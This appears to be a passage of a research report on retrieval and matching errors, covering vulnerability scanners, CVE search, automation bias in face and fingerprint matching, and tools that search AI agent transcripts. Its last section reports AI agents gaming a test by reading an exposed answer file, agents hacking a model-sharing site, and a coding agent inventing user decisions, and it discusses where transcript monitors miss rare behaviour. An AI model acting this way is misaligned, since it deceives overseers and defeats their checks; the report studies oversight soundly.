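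Scanners also differ in which identifiers they use. *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025) found that FOSSA displays every component on the list it receives but looks up only those with a package URL, a standard address for a software package. A user could easily assume that the components it didn't look up are safe.

*SBOMproof* (2025) measured errors in scans of containers, which are packages that bundle an application with the software it needs. Docker's scanner produced many false alarms on Debian, a version of Linux, because it searched for strings of text in the notes attached to CVE records. In four sets of results for Trivy, a widely used scanner, precision ranged from 0.89 to 1.00, but recall ranged from 0.14 to 1.00. In the set with the lowest recall, Trivy missed 67 of 78 vulnerabilities but raised no false alarms,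 so checking only the vulnerabilities it reported would have revealed no errors.

*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) reports that Trivy and another scanner, Grype, gave almost identical results when they started from the same accurate list of components, although they use different vulnerability databases. Much of the disagreement between scanners may therefore come from poor component lists. Two scanners can also agree and both be wrong, so the researchers still inspected source code by hand to find out which warnings were real.

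When a vulnerability report doesn't identify the affected library, a language model can try to. *VulLibGen* (2023) had a model write the package's name, then used a search step to reduce invented names. Its accuracy averaged 80.6% across four programming languages, up from 72.1% for the best previous method, but a security team relying on it would still have checked the wrong library for about one report in five.

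### Two flaws with nearly the same description

The following records are invented, but the situation is common. Dixit and colleagues note that near-duplicate CVE descriptions often appear weeks or months apart. Radaideh and Khreis found five separate CVEs for a single version of the logging library Log4j.

- **Record A:** Improper input validation in the upload module of ExampleServer 4.0 to 4.2.6 allows a remote user to crash the service. Update to 4.2.7.
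- **Record B:** Improper input validation in the upload module of ExampleServer 4.2.7 to 4.3.1 allows a remote user to crash the service. Update to 4.3.2.

A hospital read record A when it came out and updated its server to 4.2.7. When record B arrives three months later, the hospital is vulnerable again and needs to install 4.3.2. An analyst who mistakes B for a duplicate of A will close the ticket, because the hospital has already installed the update that A recommends.

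The two descriptions have 23 words each, counting a version number as one word, and differ in only three places. If each description is turned into a list of word counts, multiplying the two counts for each word and adding the results gives 29. Both lists have a squared length of 31, so their cosine similarity is 29/31, or 0.94. A neural network would give a different number, but probably also a high one, as with the reversed instructions in Frias's audit.

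The high score is correct in one sense, since the two flaws are alike. A researcher studying weaknesses in upload modules would want to see both records together. But the hospital needs to know whether version 4.2.7 is affected, which depends on a few characters.

Keyword search doesn't distinguish the two descriptions either. A search for "ExampleServer 4.2.7" matches both, because 4.2.7 is the safe version in A and the first vulnerable version in B. The descriptions are the same length and contain each search term once, so BM25 gives them identical scores. If the hospital had installed 4.3.0, the version number would match neither record, although B covers it.

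A program can get the right answer from structured fields with two comparisons. Version 4.2.7 is later than 4.2.6, so A does not apply. It is in the range 4.2.7 to 4.3.1, so B does. The program has to compare the parts of a version as numbers, because alphabetical order would put 4.10 before 4.9.

A search tool for this job should therefore look up any CVE number first, then the product and version, and use text similarity only for what those lookups don't resolve. Records with different CVE numbers should stay separate, however similar their text, unless an analyst finds that one is a duplicate. The audits of product data show that a record may list the wrong versions or have no product field, so an empty result calls for caution. In that case semantic search can find candidates for an analyst to read, but it can't establish that the software is safe.

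### Keyword, embedding and combined search compared

*HackerSignal* (2026) directly compares search methods on security records. Its 1,990 test queries came from advisories, software fixes, bug reports and archives of known exploits. For each query, the search had to find the right CVE among about 340,000 records.

BM25 had an MRR of 0.636, while the embedding models and a combined method all scored between 0.682 and 0.714. The combined method, which scored 0.711, reordered BM25's top 100 results, with 70% of the weight on the embedding score. On a subset of 1,072 queries where all the methods did worse, the differences were larger. The two best embedding models scored about 0.55, the combined method 0.48 and BM25 0.37.

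The combined method probably fell behind because, like any reranker, it could not recover records missing from its shortlist. The same problem would explain its result on 429 queries from an exploit archive, where its MRR was 0.29, compared with 0.46 for the embedding model BGE. A design that merges separate keyword and embedding lists avoids this problem.

The overall averages obscure how much the scores depend on the source of the query. More than half of the queries came from GitHub's security advisories, and on these the combined method scored 0.95. Advisories often reuse the wording of the CVE record, so these queries were probably close to copies of the text being searched for. A team that searches mostly with its own analysts' notes will probably get results closer to those for the exploit archive.

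Nearly a quarter of the benchmark's queries contained the correct CVE number but, surprisingly, removing CVE numbers from the text changed no method's MRR by more than 0.004. *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) recommends keyword search because it can match such numbers exactly. Either the queries with numbers were already easy, or the methods treated the numbers as ordinary text. A direct lookup would have answered those queries without ranking, as long as the program could tell which number was meant when a text mentioned several. The average score might rise only slightly, but the matches for those queries would be certain.

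*CortexCTI* (2026) describes a tool for AI agents that investigate cyberattacks, and it merges the two lists by rank. If a record is in position r₁ by keywords and r₂ by embeddings, its score is:

score = 1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂)

In the paper's example, an agent searches for a type of phishing. The program keeps only records that contain the required terms, which cuts the candidates from five to three. The right record ranks first by keywords and second by embeddings, so it scores 1/61 + 1/62, or 0.0325. Another record ranked first by embeddings and third by keywords would score 0.0323. The agent then uses the top-scoring record's identifier to fetch the official definition and compares it with the behaviour it has observed.

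That last check matters because merging by rank discards any sign that every candidate is poor. A record that comes first in both lists scores 0.0328 whether it is a perfect match or the least bad of several irrelevant ones. Merging would not help the hospital either, since records A and B would be adjacent in both lists.

### Records of AI vulnerabilities

Searches for the security records of AI software are prone to the same confusions over names. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) searched GitHub's security advisories for terms related to large language models and found 295. Two researchers checked what each affected package did. They judged that 226 advisories concerned software built around language models, 34 possibly did, and 35 concerned unrelated packages whose advisories used the terms. The keyword search had a precision of between 77% and 88%, depending on whether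 the 34 possible cases count as correct matches.

*Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) reports a similar problem with searching for vulnerabilities by package name. The results included unrelated software with similar names, so the researchers checked each one against the package name, the address of its source code and the registry that distributes it. Both studies measured or corrected word-matching errors. Neither tested semantic search or covered the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public catalogue of AI system failures, so they don't estimate how precise a similarity search of AVID would be.

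## Experiments on people who are given suggested matches

No published experiment appears to have measured how often editors of an AI incident database or analysts of a vulnerability database accept wrong suggested links. The best evidence comes from face recognition and fingerprint work, where software ranks the images in a large database by similarity to one image and a person decides whether any of them match it.

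### Tests in security work

The closest task in security is triage, in which an analyst separates real threats from false alarms. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a trial with 167 security analysts, who each reviewed 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group of 52 received the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. A group of 56 received them sorted by an AI agent's verdicts, and also saw each verdict, a short reason for it and information about the agent's accuracy. The remaining 59 received the sorted emails without any sign that AI had sorted them.

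This design separates two effects that the panel of similar incidents combines. Any difference between the first and third groups must come from the order of the emails, and any difference between the second and third must come from what the AI told the analysts. The operators of an incident database could run the same trial with three versions of its panel. But the analysts were deciding whether one email was dangerous, which is a different skill from deciding whether two records belong together.

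Other studies in security are smaller or further from the task. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), 12 analysts and 12 graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four styles of AI explanation. Every alert came with an explanation, so the study can compare the styles but cannot show how people would have done without one. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested a tool that picks out the relevant details of an alert, but on non-experts, and left tests with analysts to future work. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies have examined how trust signals affect analysts' decisions.

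### Lists of similar faces

The Australian Passport Office uses face recognition to catch applicants who already hold a passport under another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) simulated this check in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. For each application photo, the software searched more than a million passport photos and returned the eight most similar faces. On half of the trials, the researchers replaced the least similar of the eight with an older photo of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say the applicant wasn't there.

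In the first experiment, 36 students judged 300 lists each. They were right on 45.1% of the lists for adults in their forties, 41.1% for teenagers and young adults, and 39.0% for children. The second experiment compared three groups, with 180 lists per person and 18 seconds per list.

| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers | 24 | 48.1% |
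| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, which is better than the students or the ordinary passport officers, but would never have caught a fraud. The officers check about 60 of these lists a day at work. Their length of service ranged from two months to 26 years and was unrelated to their accuracy.

The examiners did better because they picked fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was on the list, they chose somebody else about 20 percentage points less often than the other groups, but they were just as likely to overlook the applicant and say that nobody matched. Because only seven examiners took part, their true average could be anywhere from about 54% to 85%.

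White and colleagues could not tell whether the examiners had learned their skill or had always had it. A later study, *Selecting police super-recognisers*, gave a version of the test to people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. Those who met a strict standard averaged 73.4%, and those who met a looser one 65.4%. Both groups did about as well as facial examiners, so talent may explain much of the difference. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* used the task to work out which passport staff should check the lists.

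Part of the difficulty comes from the search itself, which can make the human's job harder as the database grows. In an earlier experiment, people made errors on 30% of line-ups of ten faces that researchers had assembled by hand. White's participants did much worse, partly because the two photos of each adult were almost ten years apart on average. But ageing cannot explain why they also made so many errors when the applicant was absent. White and colleagues suggest that software searching a huge database finds strangers who look more like the applicant than those a person would find.

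The experiment probably overstates how often passport officers raise false alarms and understates how often they miss real frauds. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. If officers wrongly picked a face from half of the lists without a match, they would raise about 200 false alarms for each real fraud, and the office would soon notice. Staff at work are presumably more cautious than that. In laboratory studies, people who check identity cards miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare, so officers may overlook more real frauds than the participants did.

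### The effect of rank and scores

White and colleagues shuffled the faces on each list, so their experiment cannot show whether people favour the top result. Dror and colleagues tested this in 2012 with 23 working fingerprint examiners. They added 3,680 lists of 15 prints each to the examiners' normal casework. Some lists included the matching print, which the researchers had placed at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom.

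The matching print's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or called it inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to make a false identification near the top of the list, even when the correct print was further down. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) adds that examiners spent more time on whichever print came first. Looking most closely at the top results is usually sensible, because most real matches in fingerprint systems appear there. It becomes harmful when the top result is only the best of a poor set, as it was on the page about the Claude breach.

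The similarity scores of the matching prints had no effect on Dror's examiners. Stewart and Kukucka got a similar result with faces. They asked 149 adults online to compare a surveillance image of a robber with three men whom a face recognition program had supposedly suggested. All three were lookalikes and presumably innocent. Each man had a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84.

Participants gave the man with the highest score an average similarity rating of 4.21 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the other two. But the scores made no visible difference to whom they accused. Of the 110 people who picked somebody, 34.5% chose the man with the highest score, 31.8% the man with the middle score and 33.6% the man with the lowest. With so few people choosing, the true share for the highest score could be as high as 43%, so the experiment could have missed a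 modest effect.

Biographical details had a clearer effect. In a second task, each of three other men had a randomly assigned background. Of the 84 participants who picked somebody, 51.2% chose the man with convictions for similar crimes, 26.2% chose the man who had supposedly been in prison when the crime took place, and 22.6% chose the man who had served in the military.

This may mean that words bias people more than numbers do, in which case an incident's title could influence a reader more than a similarity score. But the two tasks also differed in the race of the men shown, who were White in the task with scores and Black in the task with biographies. Most participants were White, and people find it harder to compare faces of another race. Many participants also paid little attention, and only 21 made fewer than two errors on a check of six statements about what they had just seen.

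Most participants also picked someone when the right answer was "none of them". In the task with scores, 74% accused an innocent man, and in the task with biographies, 57% did.

### What a label does to a judgment

When people see a list of suggested matches, they also learn that the software rated the items as similar. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of this kind of information on 376 volunteers. The volunteers rated 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certain that the faces belonged to different people to certain that they belonged to the same person. Some volunteers also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or another human. Every pair appeared with one label in one version of the test and the other label in the second version, so the label was wrong half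 the time.

The labels moved ratings by a full step on the scale. Volunteers reported less trust in humans than in computers, but both sources influenced them equally.

Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out whether the labels made people less able to tell faces apart or only more willing to answer "same". If H is the share of matching pairs that a person calls the same and F is the share of non-matching pairs that the person calls the same, the ability to tell them apart is:

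d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. A person with a lower threshold for answering "same" has a higher H and F but the same d′. The volunteers were as good at telling faces apart with the labels as without them, so only their threshold had changed. They still looked at the faces but needed less evidence to agree with the label.

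The invented figures below show what this can do to accuracy. All three rows have a d′ of 1.68.

| Label | Matching pairs called "same" | Non-matching pairs called "same" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% |
| "Same person" | 90% | 34% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 10% |

This person is right 80% of the time without labels, 90% with a correct label, and 66% with a wrong one. The labels therefore help if more than about 58% of them are correct. If 90% are correct, the person's accuracy rises to about 88%, which is better than working alone but worse than always following the labels.

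The panel labels every suggestion "similar incidents". By these figures, that label would improve readers' judgments only if at least about 60% of the suggestions were relevant, and fewer than half were in the sample of ten incident pages. The calculation assumes that irrelevant suggestions are as hard to spot as a stranger's face, but irrelevant incident reports are often easier to spot.

### The Brandon Mayfield case

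On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI, whose examiners wrongly attributed it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, explains in detail how the error happened.

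Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, marked seven features of the print and searched databases holding the prints of more than 47 million people. One search returned 20 candidates from arrest records. Mayfield, whom police had fingerprinted as a teenager in 1985, was fourth. Green decided that the prints matched and, following the unit's normal practice, did not compare the remaining candidates on that list. The print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The FBI received Daoud's prints only after the Spanish police had identified him, so the list probably did not include him.

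The two men's fingerprints were unusually alike. Green charted 15 points of agreement between Mayfield's print and the one on the bag, and other examiners later used ten of the same points to identify Daoud. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that searching a huge database brings up "those prints most likely to confuse an examiner". A suspect found by other means would have been much less likely to have such a similar print.

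The other five points did not exist on Daoud's finger. They were blurred places in the print from the bag, which Green interpreted as features because Mayfield's clearer print had features in the same positions. None was among the seven points he had marked before the search. The upper left of the bag print plainly did not match Mayfield's, so Green decided that part came from a separate touch.

According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, several people then looked at the match. John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years of experience, verified it, knowing that Green had already declared a match. Michael Wieners, one of the unit's chiefs, reviewed their work and agreed. He later told investigators that his respect for both men had biased him. At least two other examiners saw the prints informally and noticed differences. Neither had enough time to study them properly, and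 only one thought he might have mentioned his concerns.

On 13 April, the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. Two days later, without asking why, the FBI's examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident". Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May. Kenneth Moses, an expert the court had appointed to check the print, agreed with the FBI. Mayfield spent 14 days in custody, by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's count. He was released on 20 May, the day after Spain told the FBI about Daoud.

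Investigators disagreed about why the checks had failed. A panel of seven international experts concluded that the computer match and the importance of the case had led Green to expect a match, and that knowing his conclusion had biased the later examinations. The Inspector General found too little evidence for this. Mayfield was only fourth on the list, and most searches end without an identification, so the examiners had little reason to trust the software blindly. Massey declined to be interviewed and had left no notes on his reasoning. Moses, who did not work for the FBI, made the same mistake, which suggested to the Inspector General that the prints themselves were the main cause.

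Moses's examination is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In a later presentation, he described the point at which his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so he evidently knew the FBI's answer before he reached his own. His examination was therefore not independent of the FBI's conclusion, even though it was independent of the FBI's management.

The Inspector General also thought the verification system could cause errors in other cases. Wieners, who became unit chief in 2001, had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had completed thousands of identifications. The first examiners may have been almost always right, or the verifiers may have been reluctant to object.

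Because the true source was found, investigators could establish which details the examiners had got wrong. But a single case can show only that this kind of error is possible, not how often it occurs. Ken Smith, a member of the international panel, recalled 25 to 30 wrong identifications from his 14 years on a certification board, and all but one had come from computer searches. That proportion is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all identifications began with a computer search.

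Other evidence suggests that such errors are rare. The FBI later reviewed earlier cases in which examiners had identified a single print after a database search, and according to slides on the NIST website, it found no false positives. The reviewers compared prints in much the same way as the examiners who had misidentified Mayfield, so they could have missed some errors, but they would probably have noticed a common problem.

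### Error rates with close matches

In more recent tests, most examiners very rarely made false identifications. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons* (2025), 156 examiners made 14,224 decisions about pairs of prints from searches of the FBI's newer and larger database. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.2% of decisions about prints from different people, and one participant made most of these errors. They wrongly ruled out a match in 4.2% of decisions about prints from the same person.

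No two examiners made the same false identification, but 15% of the wrong exclusions recurred. A second examiner who did not know the first examiner's answer would probably have caught the false identifications in this study, but would have repeated some of the wrong exclusions.

A small error rate per pair can add up over a whole list. If an examiner had a 0.2% chance of wrongly accepting each of 20 unrelated candidates, the chance of accepting at least one would be 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 4%. The real figure is probably lower for most examiners, because candidates near the bottom of a list are easier to dismiss and because one person made most of the errors.

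Koehler and Liu (2020), in *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)*, found a much higher error rate with prints like Mayfield's. Examiners from 125 Chinese agencies took a test that included two pairs in which the prints came from different people but had eight points of agreement, followed by one that did not fit. False identifications made up 17 of 107 answers (15.9%) for the first pair and 27 of 96 (28.1%) for the second. Most examiners who made this mistake had noted no important difference between the prints. A smaller number had seen differences but dismissed them, as Green did.

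These pairs were unusually hard, but the instructions may also have contributed to the errors because, in keeping with Chinese practice, they discouraged examiners from answering "inconclusive". In the American study, examiners called the comparison inconclusive, or the print unusable, for 30% of the pairs from different people. Some of those pairs might have become false identifications if the examiners had felt obliged to decide.

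### Matches missing from the list

An examiner who judges every candidate correctly can still miss a match that the search did not return. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics organisation at Iowa State University, summarises a study in which examiners made no false identifications. But the search placed the true source in its top ten results only 41.7% of the time, according to another CSAFE summary. For 41% of the test prints, examiners concluded there was no match, although the source was in the database. Most of these misses involved poor-quality prints.

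When the search results did not include the true source, even a careful examiner could correctly reject every candidate and then wrongly conclude that the database held no match. Editors who rely on a list of suggestions to rule out a duplicate run the same risk.

Overlooking a match that is on the list is a separate problem. White's examiners did this as often as untrained students, and how often Dror's examiners did it depended on where the match appeared. Closer attention to the candidates would help with these errors, but not with matches that the search never returned.

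### Prescriptions, annotations and medical images

*International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment on a different task, in which 2,784 people annotated data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. People with more favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer wrong suggestions.

Doctors and nurses show the same tendency when software gives them advice. A systematic review cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that wrong advice from clinical decision support leads people to make errors they would otherwise avoid, and that how the advice is presented and how much effort it takes to check both affect this. The electronic prescribing experiment described earlier found omission errors instead.

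Explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* cites some research in which explanations made people rely on AI too much, and other research in which explanations reduced over-reliance because checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. Citations in an AI answer may work the same way. A reader can quickly check a short passage if the citation leads straight to it, but may not think the question is worth the time it takes to check a claim against a 60-page report. If effort matters as much here as it did for annotators, readers will accept many unsupported claims because they have a source attached.

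People can also trust AI too little. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists did better with AI recommendations than without them, and automation bias in its purest form occurred only about 7% of the time. But they were reluctant to accept any suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestion was right. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, although the study had few cases in which to detect a change. It did move pathologists' answers closer to the AI's output when the AI was wrong.

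The pathologists had already formed an opinion when they considered the AI's recommendation. A reader who opens an incident page usually has no opinion yet about which other incidents are relevant, so the panel's suggestions can influence them more easily.

Some of the disagreement between studies probably comes from their choice of participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. People paid by the task have good reason to accept a suggestion and move on. The four studies that found no bias all had experts doing the kind of work they normally do, and the few that found bias under these conditions found much weaker evidence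 of it.

Experts may still come to trust a system more as they use it. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, novices used a simulated recognition system to help them compare faces, and their trust in automation rose after the task. The people who did best with the system also tended to be good at matching faces without it.

Frequent errors can have the opposite effect. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using an aid altogether. Readers who see a court algorithm suggested as a match for an incident about chatbot therapists may stop looking at the panel and then miss a useful suggestion on another page.

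### From faces and fingerprints to text

The 50% error rates in White's experiments should not apply to matches as obviously wrong as the COMPAS one. Two strangers can look almost identical in passport photos, and neither photo shows a name. But an incident's title often shows at once that it concerns a different technology and a different kind of harm.

The fingerprint research applies better to records that are nearly the same, such as reports of two crashes involving the same model of car. An editor who has already decided that a new report belongs to an old incident may interpret vague details to fit, as Green did with the blurred parts of the print. Editors have an advantage over fingerprint examiners because a date, place or version number can show whether two reports describe the same incident, but only if both reports include it.

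Updating the AI Incident Database's search could therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. For a chatbot incident, a better search with current data would suggest other chatbot incidents, some involving the same company and type of victim but with a different cause. Wrong suggestions would be less common, but each would take longer to recognise and be more likely to mislead.

Missing suggestions should cause much the same problems in text search as in fingerprint search, because in both cases the user sees only what the search returned.

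Users of incident databases also vary more than passport officers do. Editors do the same task regularly and care about the result, so they resemble the experts who showed little automation bias. A risk officer who visits the site once has less experience and may not know what the panel has left out.

Mistaken analogies are also harder to expose than mistaken fingerprint matches. A fingerprint has one true source, and finding it can reveal the mistake, as it did with Daoud. Almost any two incidents have something in common, so a reader who assumes there is a reason for a suggested match can usually think of one, and later evidence is unlikely to prove the reader wrong.

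## Developers' tests of tools that search AI transcripts

AI developers and safety institutes search transcripts of what people asked an AI system and what the system wrote. An agent's transcript also includes the commands it ran and their results. When a search finds nothing, overseers cannot tell whether the behaviour is absent or the tool missed it. Fingerprint examiners face the same problem when a search leaves out the true source. Most of the newer tools have a language model read every transcript instead of relying on embeddings alone, which avoids some errors but costs more.

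### Why overseers search transcripts

An agent's test score shows how often it failed but not why. In its post *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute warns that pass rates can hide important details. The institute's tests produce thousands of transcripts, which can supply some of those details.

*Introducing Docent*, by Transluce, the research lab that makes the search tool Docent, describes one test score that was too low and one that was too high. GPT-4o failed many of the hacking exercises in the InterCode test because its test machine had no network access and lacked some software. After the researchers fixed both problems, its success rate rose from 68.6% to 78%. On a harder test, Cybench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one task by reading the answer in an accidentally exposed file. When the researchers removed the answer, Claude could not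 solve the task in ten more tries.

Few people would find such faults by reading. According to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, a test with 100 tasks and ten runs of each produces millions of tokens, and a single agent transcript can contain hundreds of thousands. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had to examine over a thousand very long transcripts after OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR delegated much of the work to "often-unreliable AI agents". A small part of the OpenAI agents' activity was missing from the data, so no search could have found it.

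### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. The published version works in four steps:

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and writes a short summary, for instance of the task the user wanted done. It leaves out private details.
2. A network turns the summaries into embeddings, and an algorithm called k-means sorts them into clusters of similar summaries.
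3. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and description.
4. The program arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, which analysts explore as a map or a tree. In safety investigations, a few authorised employees can also read the original conversations.

In one investigation, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they formed a large cluster that drew attention, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Some of the abuse that Clio found was worded in ways that simple text matching would have missed.

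Clio is much less suited to rare behaviour. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. In general usage studies, Clio discards small clusters to protect privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of such a cluster. Safety investigations skip this step, but a lone dangerous request can still end up in a large cluster with a harmless title. If 99 conversations in a cluster are about chemistry homework and one is about making a poison, the title will probably mention only homework.

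### Tools that read every transcript

In the 2025 version of Docent, a user typed a question and a language model searched the transcripts for matches. Other language models then grouped short descriptions of the matches. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) describes the current version, which uses a plan made of query steps and reading steps. Query steps filter records by exact fields, such as whether the agent passed the test. In reading steps, a language model answers a question about each transcript and cites the passages it used. The user's own coding agent writes the plan, and the user can inspect every step. Transluce added this because coding agents can misread data or pick convenient examples, and neither mistake is visible in the final answer.

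The steps also show how much the model read. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* includes an example in which the model reads only 100 transcripts. A single query returns at most 10,000 rows. Users should check how many transcripts the model read before concluding that a behaviour is absent from a larger collection.

UK AISI worked with the company Meridian Labs to build Scout, a tool for searching transcripts from Inspect, UK AISI's software for testing AI models. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* describes two kinds of scanner. One looks for fixed patterns, such as an error message, and the other uses a language model to apply written criteria. Scout can split transcripts that are too long for the model and compare a scanner's answers with human labels. According to UK AISI's documentation, Inspect can now also run a scanner as part of a test and save the scanner's results with the scores.

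Some behaviour becomes visible only by comparing two parts of a transcript. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a coding agent that was supposed to interview a user about a project. Its question tool was broken, and all 16 questions went unanswered. The agent invented the user's choices and saved them in a file as settled decisions. An embedding of the whole transcript would probably place it near other planning sessions, because most of its text is about planning. A model that reads the transcript can detect that the decisions have no source.

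### What each method costs

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio costs $48.81 to process 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, of which $45 pays for the model that reads and summarises every conversation. The estimate omits embeddings, presumably because they cost so little. Clio therefore also relies on a language model to read the conversations, and uses embeddings only to organise the results. Each summary covers one question about a conversation, so a very different question may need new summaries.

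That estimate assumes 1,000 tokens per conversation, and agent transcripts are often at least 100 times longer. 100,000 transcripts of 100,000 tokens each would total 10 billion tokens. At the prices in the Clio paper, reading them would cost $2,500 with the small model and $30,000 with the larger one, excluding the charge for the answers. Each new question would cost about the same again, whereas stored embeddings can be searched again for almost nothing.

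None of these developers gives error rates for embedding search and full reading on the same transcripts, so it is unclear how much the extra spending improves accuracy.

### How Anthropic tested Clio

Anthropic's staff checked Clio's work on real conversations. They also tested the whole process on conversations that Claude had written about known topics.

| What the test measured | Data | Result |
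|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of summaries | 200 real conversations | 96% accurate |
| Conversations in the wrong cluster | 5,904 cluster assignments | 3% on average |
| Recovery of ordinary topics | 19,476 synthetic conversations, 20 topics | 94% correct |
| Recovery of harmful topics | 19,488 synthetic conversations, 18 topics | 84% correct |

The 3% error rate measures only precision, because staff looked for conversations that did not belong in a cluster but not for ones that belonged there and were placed elsewhere. The synthetic tests covered both kinds of error because every conversation had a known topic. But topics averaged about 1,000 conversations each, so the tests do not show whether Clio could find a topic with only 20. Synthetic conversations on clearly separated topics are probably also easier to sort than real ones.

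Tamkin and colleagues give several reasons for the lower score on harmful topics. Claude was evasive about such material, which affected both the test conversations and the summaries. Some topics, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice, also overlapped. An overseer might still notice a conversation that Clio had put under the wrong harmful topic.

More worryingly, when a long conversation covered several subjects, the summary sometimes left out some of the user's requests, and nothing later in the process could restore them. The model usually kept the most harmful request, which is the one an overseer would want. This may be why summaries were accurate for 98% of flagged conversations, compared with 93% of randomly chosen ones.

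All these figures are from December 2024. Newer models may make fewer mistakes in the summaries, but they would not make Clio's clusters better at showing a single unusual conversation.

### How well model readers do

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates Scout on transcripts from Cybench. The agents had done worse than expected, and in some transcripts they refused to continue. The researchers first searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few refusals, but a manual check showed that the models also refused in many other words. Someone who relied on the keyword search would have attributed the refusals it missed to a lack of skill.

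They then had a language model read each transcript and choose between four labels, from no refusal to a complete refusal. On 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled, the model chose the right label 99% of the time. When the only question was whether the agent had refused at all, its F1 score was 0.998. F1 combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the researchers calculated F1 in the usual way, this score means that the scanner made one mistake in 400 transcripts and that at least 200 of them contained refusals. With fewer refusals, a single mistake would have lowered the score further. The test therefore shows that the scanner recognises a common and fairly obvious behaviour. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner but reports the score for Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model the researchers tested.

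A scanner with the same error rate could have low precision when the behaviour is rare. If it wrongly flagged one in 400 harmless transcripts, it would raise about 250 false alarms in a collection of 100,000. If only 20 transcripts were relevant and the scanner found them all, about 7% of its flags would be correct.

Dubois and colleagues also list failures that evaluators have seen in practice. Scanners sometimes continue the agent's task instead of grading it, or report content that is clearly not in the transcript. They can also miss details in the middle of a long text. Transluce adds that model judges apply written criteria "literally and inconsistently".

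The best evidence on Docent comes from outside Transluce. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used it to look for problems in agents' test runs, then checked some of the flagged runs by hand.

| Test and problem | Flagged runs checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, failure to follow instructions | 49 | 87% |
| TAU-bench, failure to follow instructions | 36 | 94% |
| CORE-Bench, checking of work | 31 | 100% |

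These are good results, but with only 31 runs, a perfect score is compatible with a true precision of about 91%. Transluce had said in its 2025 announcement that Docent's summaries "often contain false positives", so precision may have improved or may depend on the question. The researchers did not measure recall, because looking for missed problems would have meant reading many long transcripts that Docent had not flagged. They did compare two models' answers on AssistantBench and found strong agreement, but both models could have missed the same problems.

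### When a search finds nothing

Suppose an overseer searches 100,000 transcripts for a behaviour that occurs in 20 of them. The search returns 50 transcripts, of which 10 are relevant, so precision is 20% and recall is 50%. The overseer can measure precision by reading the 50 results, but recall also depends on how many relevant transcripts are among the other 99,950.

A random sample of the rest can put a limit on that number. If the rest contains N transcripts and m of them are relevant, the chance that a random sample of n contains no relevant ones is roughly:

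(1 − n/N)^m

When a sample contains no relevant transcripts, the overseer can reject any value of m for which this chance is below 5%. For small samples, this means at most about 3/n of the rest is relevant. The table shows what the overseer could conclude from such samples of different sizes.

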